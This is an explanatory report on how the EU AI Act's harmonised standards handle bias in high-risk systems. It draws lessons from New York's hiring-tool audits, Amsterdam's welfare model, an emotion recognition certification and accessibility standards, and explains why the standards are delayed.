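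It doesn't rule one out either. The European Commission allows specifications for particular sectors, so the committee could write a separate test for lending. But the Commission also accepts specifications based on processes or methods, and wants "objectively verifiable criteria" only where applicable. A bias standard consisting mostly of procedures could therefore satisfy the request.

The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. The European Ombudsman has pointed out that the two bodies must make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Whether to compare refusal rates or false positive rates is one of those choices, because it affects which borrowers the standard protects.

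### What the draft can borrow from ISO

JTC 21 had an earlier document to build on. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on bias in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24027, in 2021, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in 2023. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) explains that the report defines terms, describes 23 types of bias, groups their sources, and sets out ways to assess and treat them.

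The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), covers the whole life of a system, from collecting data to using the finished product. Its metrics include demographic parity, which compares selection rates, and equalised odds, which compares both error rates. The report gives an auditor several ways to examine a credit model, but no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

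A later text, ISO/IEC TS 12791, concentrates on treating bias. iTeh Standards' catalogue *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* describes it as a set of techniques for addressing unwanted bias in classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). Both tasks occur in credit scoring. A developer might give more weight to under-represented borrowers during training, or adjust the model's scores afterwards. A tool that summarises CVs performs neither task, so the techniques may not suit it. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text in November 2024 as a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard.

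The bias draft appears to follow the same structure as these texts, from types and examples of bias to measures and methods of reduction, and it shares their idea of "unwanted" bias. It has to add requirements that match Article 10. Davis and Schmidt argue that the existing texts avoid the questions of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly, because an international body would struggle to agree on such politically sensitive matters. A European committee has an advantage because EU law already settles some of these questions. But Davis and Schmidt warn that its standard could still be too vague to help providers, or too prescriptive for the many kinds of AI system and the differing values of the societies that use them.

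The Commission also allows JTC 21 to use ISO texts only if they are compatible with the purpose of the AI Act, including its definitions and the EU's values. Each harmonised standard must explain any difference between its definitions and the Act's, and the Act's definitions prevail. Bias is harder to check this way because the Act does not define it.

### Risk to the company or to the borrower

The European Commission has ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is unsuitable for supporting the Act's requirement for a quality management system. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in how they understand risk and in what their management systems are for.

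ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Suppose the credit company discovers that its model underrates Roma applicants. The company might face a lawsuit, bad publicity or lost sales, and a manager might rate that risk low if nobody outside was likely to notice the problem, even though the harm to the applicants would be just as great.

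ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies. A company could follow it and protect borrowers well, but its certificate would mainly show that the company manages AI in line with its own policies and objectives. By contrast, prEN 18228's drafters have stated explicitly that the document is not for managing risks that organisations face.

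Even so, CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for comment until 12 February 2026 because they aim to adopt it as a European standard. ETUC notes that they do not intend to harmonise it under the AI Act. If they adopt it, a software company could accurately advertise that it follows a European standard on AI management, but it would not gain the presumption of conformity by doing so.

### Who decides which bias is unwanted?

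The word "unwanted" matters because ISO's texts define bias as any systematic difference in how a system treats certain people, groups or objects. A credit model has to treat people differently, because banks buy it to separate likely defaulters from reliable borrowers. A standard therefore needs a way to tell which differences a system should produce and which it should not. The specification is an obvious place to look, since it describes what the developers are trying to build. The Act leaves it to the provider to define a system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

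A provider could write a harmful bias into the specification. Suppose the credit company tells its developers to give part-time workers lower scores. The model does so, and most of the people who get lower scores are women. Read literally, a standard that covered only unwanted bias would not cover this bias, because the company got what it specified. Yet EU equality law can treat a neutral rule as indirect discrimination regardless of intent.

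The scope leaves unclear how far this problem extends. It "includes" unwanted bias, so the draft may cover other kinds too, but ETUC's newsletter summarises the draft more narrowly, as addressing bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. The scope also refers to both parties' specifications, although a vendor normally writes its own before it knows which banks will buy the product. If a bank wanted to favour applicants who resemble its existing customers and the vendor did not, the wording would not show whose wishes count.

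Supporters of the draft can reply that the law limits the provider's choice. Article 10 identifies the biases that matter by their likely effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and discrimination, not by what the provider wants. Under the Commission's request, a standard may not define a term in a way that contradicts the Act's objectives, even if the Act leaves that term undefined. And if a standard covers only part of a legal requirement, its Annex Z has to list what is missing. The annex of a standard limited to unwanted bias would therefore have to show that the standard covered only part of Article 10, and a company that had specified a bias would get no presumption of conformity for it.

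The risk management standard, prEN 18228, also requires the company to consider risks to fundamental rights from the system's intended use as well as from its misuse. A rule that lowers part-time workers' scores could create such a risk even though the company chose it deliberately.

These replies work well against a company that openly specifies a discriminatory rule. They are weaker when the specification does not mention the affected group. If nobody at the company has thought about part-time workers, an auditor cannot tell from the specification whether a lower score for them is unwanted. Risk management may not help either, because the company also sets the criteria for acceptable risk. It could describe the lower score as a normal part of credit scoring in the specification and as an acceptable risk in its risk management documents.

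The committee could close much of this gap by prescribing the specification's contents. It could require the company to list every characteristic that EU equality law protects in the relevant sector, state which differences it expects between the groups defined by each characteristic, and justify each difference. The company would still decide what it wanted, but an auditor could check the list against the law and see whether a protected group had been left out.

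### What could an auditor verify?

How much an audit can show depends on the clauses the auditor must check. A bias clause can limit outcomes, require the company to measure and report them, or require it to follow a procedure.

A limit on outcomes gives the clearest result. For example, a standard could say that the share of future defaulters a credit model misses must not differ by more than five percentage points between any two groups. An auditor with access to the model could test this on a suitable set of past loans that records each borrower's group and whether they defaulted, then pass or fail the product. But the bank's model from the earlier example would pass even though it refuses reliable borrowers from group A four times as often as those from group B, because it misses the same share of defaulters in both groups.

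A limit on approval rates would stop that model but could let others through. Suppose the women who apply for loans are, on average, better credit risks than the men. A model could deduct points from every woman because of her sex and still approve 70% of both women and men. A woman who was refused a loan because of the deduction would have a strong case for direct discrimination. To catch this, an auditor would have to change the sex recorded on otherwise identical applications and see whether the scores changed.

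Under a duty to measure and report, the company might have to record correct and incorrect approvals and refusals for each sex and age group. An auditor could recalculate the figures from the model's outputs and check that the company had included all the required groups and reported the same figures in the technical file. The company would pass if it accurately reported the gap between groups A and B, and could then sell the model unless another requirement prevented it.

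An equality body or a court can still use that disclosure later. Its value depends heavily on which groups the report covers. If the company has no data on ethnicity and the standard lets it leave out whatever it cannot measure, the report may show small gaps by sex and age but omit a much larger gap by ethnicity. A standard could require the company to list the groups it did not test and explain why, so that readers would at least know what the evidence does not cover.

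The third type of clause, a duty to follow a procedure, is the easiest to write for every kind of system. It might require the company to examine its data for bias, look for a less harmful version of the model, and have a named manager approve the remaining risk. An auditor could inspect records, interview staff, and check that the company set its criteria before seeing the test results. But the company could take every step, find a serious disadvantage for women, record that the disadvantage falls within its criteria, and keep the model unchanged.

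Procedures are more useful when they produce evidence that someone else can test. A company required only to "consider alternatives" could try two nearly identical models and stop. But if it has to keep every version it seriously considered, with the accuracy and refusal rates of each, an auditor could see whether it rejected a version that was just as accurate and less harmful to women. That record would help a court decide whether the bank had a less discriminatory alternative, though it would not prove discrimination.

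The final bias standard will probably rely mostly on measurement and procedure. Davenport's outline has a chapter of management requirements, a process for assessing bias in datasets and a list of measures, but no heading for limits on outcomes. The risk draft expressly leaves acceptable levels to the provider. A limit could still appear within a clause or in a later standard for one sector, but the committee has not publicly indicated that it plans one.

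### The drafting checklist

Before it cites a standard, the Commission checks more than whether the text covers the right articles. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it would use a checklist that it had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, originally for the outside consultants who assess most harmonised standards. The checklist includes these criteria:

- Requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
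- Tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that a company can show in an objectively verifiable way that it meets the law.
- Requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not a company or its competence or resources.
- The standard agrees with EU legislation, and avoids interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.

The small-parts cylinder for toys meets these criteria easily. A bias standard that only required a credit company to use "suitable fairness metrics" would not, because the company could choose the metrics that made its model look best. To prevent that, the committee would have to specify the metrics, the groups and the test population, or give a rule for choosing them.

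The committee must also avoid interpreting the law. A limit of five percentage points would remove the company's discretion, but it would also set a number for "appropriate measures" in Article 10 that neither the Act nor the case law supplies. Without a number, two companies could respond to the same gap in different ways. In its request, the Commission recognises that standards cannot always consider every intended purpose, and in that case it wants them to offer a range of options for the provider to assess. The drafters can reconcile this with the checklist only by explaining which option suits which circumstances. For lending, they could require refusal rates for all applicants and error rates for those whose repayment is known.

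A vendor's bias result may be reproducible but not hold for the bank that uses the model. Two auditors who run the same credit model on the same records, with the same cut-off, should get the same figures. But a bank in another region has different applicants and may set a different cut-off, so it could find a large gap between groups where the vendor found none. Requiring vendors to publish the test data's main characteristics and report results at several cut-offs would help the bank judge whether the vendor's test is relevant.

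The criterion on products and companies looks like the most serious obstacle, since most workable duties on bias tell a company what to investigate, record and decide. Applied strictly, it would favour limits on outcomes, which the law leaves open. But the Commission cannot apply it strictly to every AI standard, because it requested one on the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and such a standard must set requirements for organisations. Article 10 likewise requires "data governance and management practices", so the Commission has good reason to accept a bias standard that regulates how a company works. The risk draft may further test the Commission's flexibility, since it includes clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence.

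The Commission first used the checklist on these drafts in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed everything the committee had written for the AI Act. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. How the standards fit together matters especially for bias, because one investigation of a credit model may need all three drafts. Under the Commission's request, a clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. A company that followed the dataset standard but not the bias standard would therefore not be presumed to have dealt properly with the bias it found.

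## What happened when fairness or equal access was turned into an audit?

Fairness audits have been better at producing figures than at showing how a system treats people. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, but researchers found few published audits, and most of those were missing data on some applicants' race or sex. Amsterdam corrected a bias in a welfare model during testing, then found different biases when it tried the model on new applicants. Researchers who certified their own emotion recognition system passed it on fairness, although it did badly on faces of people aged 70 or over. The European accessibility standard, EN 301 549, has come closest to making an equality aim testable, largely because its tests check the product rather than outcomes for groups of people.

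### New York's formula

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023.

City rules specify what the auditor calculates. For a tool that selects applicants, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the formula as:

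impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In one example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of race and sex.

Under the American "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the counterpart of "particular disadvantage" in EU indirect discrimination law. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, though the figure might help an applicant who sued under another law.

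When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top ten would interview no women.

Auditors applied even a fixed formula differently. By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the most selected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor, or a standards body, to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The paper therefore treats the law as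 an example of problems that AI audits face generally.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders usually cannot check that decision.

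Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering the period to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

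In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

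The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence and their data. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This suggests that publishing audits under a European standard would achieve little unless inspectors also had a reliable way to check them.

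The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits under the law, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

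Since then, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has gained a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement could make Local Law 144 more effective, but it would not add a threshold or fix the median test.

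From October 2027, by contrast, Connecticut will require employers to tell people about AI tools used in employment decisions, but it will not require bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers have some reason to test.

### When nobody knows an applicant's race or sex

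Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the New York audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors calculate the impact ratio without these applicants, though they must report how many they left out.

The researchers worked out how much this could matter. Let n be the number of known applicants from a group, a the number of them the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between:

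a/(n + x) and (a + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the earlier example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's 50% could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

Across the audits that disclosed enough for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as known ones, the share fell to 28%. That assumption is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do, and there is no way to tell from the audit how they differ.

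Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often removed Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. A similar rule in Europe would exclude Roma applicants from many audits. European providers would also probably start with less data on ethnicity than American ones, even though the AI Act lets them use such data to find bias.

Auditors can use invented "test data" when they have too little real data for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One audit gave its imaginary applicants random scores, so it did not measure how the real tool treats anyone. Another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

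Companies made confident claims despite these weaknesses. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. A European standard could reduce this problem by requiring anyone who claims a pass to state, alongside the claim, the share of people with missing demographic data.

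### How large a sample does an audit need?

Complete data can still be too scarce. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the ratio of 0.8 is an estimate, and another 200 applicants would probably give a different one. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a ratio starts with the standard error of its logarithm:

√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = 0.158

The interval for the logarithm is ln 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.158, which converts back to a range of 0.59 to 1.09 for the ratio. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at well under two thirds of the men's rate, and also with one that selects women at a slightly higher rate than men. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the range would narrow to 0.78–0.83, which still would not show whether the true ratio is above 0.8.

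A standard with a numerical limit would have to specify whether the estimate or the whole interval around it must meet the limit. If only the estimate counts, a small vendor can pass or fail by luck. If the whole interval must be above 0.8, many small vendors will fail because they have too few applicants, even if their tools are fair. A committee could avoid both problems by allowing a third verdict, "not enough evidence", but it would then have to decide whether the vendor may sell the tool in the meantime.

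New York allows auditors to combine data from many employers, which makes the sample larger but can hide disparities at individual employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines applications that employers screened with a tool from one vendor, pymetrics, and argues that pooling them all is an improper, or at least incomplete, way to apply the four-fifths rule. Regulators wrote the rule to identify discrimination by a single employer.

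Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool selects 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white applicants. Another 100 from each group apply for finance jobs, and it selects 20 Black and 40 white applicants. Overall it has selected 80 of the 200 applicants in each group, so the impact ratio is 1, but for finance jobs the ratio is 0.5. Splitting the applicants by job reveals a disparity, unlike in the Berkeley admissions data, where splitting them by department made one disappear.

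*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a study of 4 million applications to 1,700 positions. By the four-fifths rule, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the tool disadvantaged their racial group. About 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the tool had advanced those candidates at the same rate as the most favoured group.

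Checking each position separately brings back the problem of small samples. The study included only positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race, so it could not assess the smallest applicant pools. It also required disparities to be statistically significant, which reduces false alarms but makes real discrimination in small pools easy to miss.

### Amsterdam's corrected model

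New York's law does not require anyone to reduce a disparity. Amsterdam tried to reduce disparities in its model, Smart Check, before using it. The city wanted the model to identify which welfare applications needed investigation for errors or possible fraud, a choice caseworkers had been making themselves. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an account of the project, after the city gave them access to the model and its results.

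Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. But when they tested the model on past cases, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then gave some cases in the training data more weight than others, and the disparity largely disappeared in testing.

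The city then ran a three-month pilot on new applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men. It was also no better than the caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. Amsterdam abandoned the project later that year.

Several things could explain why the correction did not carry over. The developers had adjusted the model to fit records of past investigations, and the people in those records may have differed from the new applicants. Correcting for nationality could also still leave a disparity between men and women. Some of the new disparities may have been due to chance, since a short pilot includes few wrongly flagged people from each group.

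The outcome was also hard to measure. An investigation showed whether Smart Check had been right to flag someone, but the city could not be sure that there was nothing to find on applicants whom nobody investigated. Similarly, a bank cannot be sure whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

Under the AI Act, the provider of such a tool would normally assess it under internal control. The provider could have included Amsterdam's first successful test in its technical file in good faith, and an auditor might have found nothing wrong. The city found the problem during the pilot because it compared the groups again on new cases. A bias standard could require providers to make the same comparison soon after a system goes into use, with groups and a metric they chose in advance.

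An annual audit does not necessarily show whether a hiring tool still treats applicants in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of New York's 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, so those audits could show only that the auditor had repeated the calculation.

### Certifying an emotion recognition system

In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will need to combine many such tests into an overall judgement. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried this with software that reads emotions from faces, originally used in the art installation RIOT to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. They rebuilt the original version as a baseline, improved it, and assessed the result with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

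The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthy AI. The researchers assessed two of them, reliability and fairness. The baseline chose the correct emotion out of four in 54% of cases, which seemed tolerable in the documentation. But technical tests showed that its average confidence was about 27%, close to the 25% accuracy of random guessing. Reviewers who checked only the documented accuracy would have missed this.

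The improved system had a larger neural network and more training images. Its accuracy was 68%, above the researchers' 60% minimum, and its confidence rose to 79%. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the gain of 14 percentage points does not reliably measure the improvement. Higher confidence is not always better either, because a system that is 79% confident but only 68% accurate is overconfident.

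For fairness, the main improvement was that the researchers could now measure it. The original images had no information on sex, race or age, so the team used other software to estimate these characteristics. This solved the problem of missing data but introduced another source of error, since the software can misjudge someone's race or age. The results were:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women / men | 69.8% / 66.2% |
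| Caucasian / Asian / African-American | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
| Under 70 / 70 and over | above 68% / 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues judged the differences by sex and race acceptable, but gave no numerical limit for an acceptable gap. They left the gap of more than 20 points for older people as a known limitation, because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They add that this gap would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. They still concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness requirements.

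The intended purpose therefore affected the verdict as much as the measurements did. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but a company selling to banks could similarly describe the typical customer as someone of working age and treat poor results for pensioners as a limitation to document.

Autischer and colleagues state that their assessment does not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider would first have to check that the use was legal, since the AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. It would then still have to complete the formal conformity assessment.

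Providers might not be able to self-certify, since emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses that generally need assessment by a notified body while harmonised standards are missing. The catalogue could still help a provider prepare its evidence, and in this case using it led the researchers to fix defects.

### Combinations such as age and sex

The emotion recognition results cover age and sex separately, so they don't show whether the system is worse for older women than for older men. New York's audits show why such combinations matter. Gerchick and colleagues found impact ratios below 0.8 only in comparisons by race or by combined race and sex, so an auditor who compared only men and women would have missed them.

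The law does not require auditors to examine age or disability, alone or in combination. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this gap partly to industry lobbying. Adding these characteristics would make the audits more useful, but some groups would be very small. If 5% of 2,000 applicants are over 60, the auditor has 100 older applicants and perhaps 50 older women. If one in ten of those women belongs to an ethnic minority, only five remain, and one decision changes their selection rate by 20 percentage points.

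More combinations also produce more false alarms. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and five age bands make 70 groups. If an auditor ran 70 separate tests of a fair tool at the usual 5% significance level, three or four would probably show a disparity by chance. A standard could have auditors test a short list of combinations where earlier evidence suggests a problem, and follow up with more data when they find a disparity. They would then miss discrimination that nobody had thought to look for.

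### Accessibility, the closest precedent

EN 301 549 avoids most of these statistical problems. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI published it in 2014 to set accessibility requirements that aim to give disabled people equal access to digital products and services, including websites, software and ticket machines. The Commission has cited it under the 2016 Web Accessibility Directive, which covers the websites and apps of public bodies.

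The standard starts from the needs of different users, such as people who cannot see, hear or use their hands easily. It turns these needs into individual requirements, most of which apply only under a stated condition. For example, a video needs captions if it has sound. An annex gives a pass-or-fail test for each requirement. For web pages, the version cited in 2021 takes 50 criteria from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, an international set of rules.

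One of those criteria concerns text that people with poor sight may struggle to read. It uses the formula:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05)/(L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance (roughly, the brightness) of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. On a white background, one shade of grey passes at 4.54 and the next lighter shade fails at 4.48. The auditor does not need to know how many readers have poor sight or compare their results with other readers', so missing group data and small samples are not a problem. The page can pass before anyone uses it.

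Other criteria need judgement. An image must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose and that screen-reading software can read aloud to a blind person. A computer can check that the text exists, but a person has to decide whether "chart" adequately describes a chart of hospital waiting times.

Auditors often disagree about such questions. In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper asked 22 experts and 27 non-experts to evaluate four web pages. The intended benchmark was 80% agreement among knowledgeable inspectors on whether a page met a criterion, and about half the criteria fell short of it. The experts also missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false.

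Passing the criteria does not guarantee that disabled people can use a site either. In *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues had 32 blind people carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. The WCAG 2.0 criteria covered only 50.4% of them. On some sites, developers had used a recommended technique, but users still had the problem it was meant to solve. Both studies concern an older version of the guidelines, and WCAG 2.1 has added criteria since, so the figures may not apply to EN 301 549 today. The studies still suggest that a standard should combine inspection with tests by the people it aims to help.

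A bias standard could copy part of this method. An auditor can test the tool itself by changing the sex on otherwise identical job applications, which requires no data on real applicants' sex. But the auditor still has to compare groups to find indirect discrimination.

Accessibility law also lets users report problems that an audit missed. Under the Web Accessibility Directive, public bodies must give users a way to report inaccessible content, and member states must provide a procedure for enforcing complaints. A blind user usually knows when a form doesn't work, but a rejected job applicant rarely knows whether a tool was biased.

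## Why are the standards late, and was the delay predictable?

The AI Act's standards are late mainly because the Commission wanted a whole set of new standards in less time than Europe normally takes to produce one, and asked for them before the law was final. Experts predicted the delay, though at first they underestimated its length. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard, on quality management. The bias standard was still a draft more than a year after its second deadline. The EU responded by postponing the rules for hiring and lending software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

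### From the first request to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023 and wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the committee missed that deadline. The Commission issued a new request in June 2025 with an end-of-August deadline, which the committee also missed.

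The second deadline was never realistic for the bias standard. In November 2025, ETUC reported that the drafters tentatively expected a working draft in December. A working draft is an early version that the experts must agree on before the national bodies vote.

By then, the technical boards that oversee all CEN and CENELEC committees had stepped in. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects outside the Commission's request. Two weeks later they agreed on an exceptional package to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see the texts for final comments. If a draft won its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish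 it without the usual second vote, the formal vote.

Skipping the formal vote saves months, but comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard. Suppose a national body pointed out that the bias draft let providers leave ethnicity out of their tests. If the draft still won the enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it with that gap, and only the Commission could stop it from gaining legal effect. ETUC reported that some of the committee's experts had concerns about the boards' decisions, and that the chair had drawn up a plan to take account of them.

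The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to reach enquiry. Its working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national bodies, representing enough of the population. ETUC reported that prEN 18286 failed on both counts and drew 1,288 comments. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with the disputed comments.

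After the failed vote, the draft could no longer skip the formal vote. The fast track may have encouraged members to vote against the draft, since a "yes" would have postponed any changes they wanted until the next edition. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) confirmed on 10 July that the revised text had passed the formal vote. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation, as EN 18286:2026, to 14 October, so the Commission took about three months to cite it.

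### What was still missing in late 2026

On 21 October 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed every other standard as under development. Danish Standards had described most of the drafts individually in July. Together with the other reports on the committee's work, its list gives this picture of the main standards for providers:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
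|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public comment, until July in Denmark and November in Germany |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Public comment in Denmark until 20 August |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public comment in Denmark until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission in early 2026, before its enquiry |
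| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July, enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | With the Commission in July, enquiry expected in September |

DIN's edition of the bias draft is dated November 2026, so the enquiry may have started about two months later than the Danes expected.

JTC 21 wrote a technical report on how the future standards will fit together, so that companies can start planning before the standards are finished. A company can use the report to find out which standard will deal with bias, but not which tests the final version of that standard will require.

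### Signs that the deadlines would fail

The first deadline gave the committee 23 months. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a 2017 CEN document that puts the median time from a request to a finished standard at 28.5 months. At that pace, a standard requested in May 2023 would have been ready in October 2025.

Even that was optimistic, because the Commission needed the whole set. If each of ten standards had an even chance of being ready within the median time, and those chances were independent, the probability that all ten would be ready by then would be 1 in 1,024. The chances are not actually independent, since the same experts work on several drafts and a problem in one can delay another. But the calculation shows why a deadline based on the average standard is far too short for a large set.

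The drafters also had to start before they knew what the law would require. Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when the Commission sent its first request. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, less than ten months before the first deadline. The request changed too, and lost its explicit wording on proxy discrimination.

People who followed the process warned of the delay early. In March 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi described a "murky road to implementation" and the large part that standards would play in it. Kilian and colleagues cite a news report from 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, in which the head of EU standardisation already expected the deadline to move.

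By early 2025 the committee's schedule ran past the deadline. Kilian and colleagues found forecast voting dates of 3 June 2026 for bias, 18 June for datasets, 29 July for quality management and 30 September for risk management. The Commission's new request in June 2025 set a deadline nine months before the forecast vote on bias. A tight deadline can put pressure on a slow committee, but companies were also using these dates to plan.

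However, the forecasts were wrong about how long the delay would be. In 2024 and early 2025, most of the standards were expected to be published at the end of 2025 or the beginning of 2026. Kilian and colleagues mentioned postponing the law only as a last resort that companies could not rely on.

### Standards lag in other sectors

Smith, who also wrote about the quality management draft, sees the delay as part of a pattern in EU product law. In medical devices and radio equipment, the Commission cited the first relevant standards only after the date on which the rules were originally due to apply. The AI Act has now repeated this:

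| Rules | Original start | Actual start | First citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation | May 2020 | May 2021 | July 2021 |
| Cybersecurity of radio equipment | August 2024 | August 2025 | January 2025 |
| AI in hiring, lending and other listed uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | October 2026 |

The Medical Devices Regulation entered into force in 2017, but the first citation of harmonised standards under it came four years later and covered only five standards. The EU postponed the law's application because of the coronavirus pandemic, not because standards were missing. Once the law applied, manufacturers could still use existing standards that reflected the state of the art, although these gave no presumption of conformity under the new law. Makers of surgical instruments, for example, already had well-tested methods for checking sterility, whereas makers of hiring software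 have no comparable method for deciding whether a difference between groups is acceptable.

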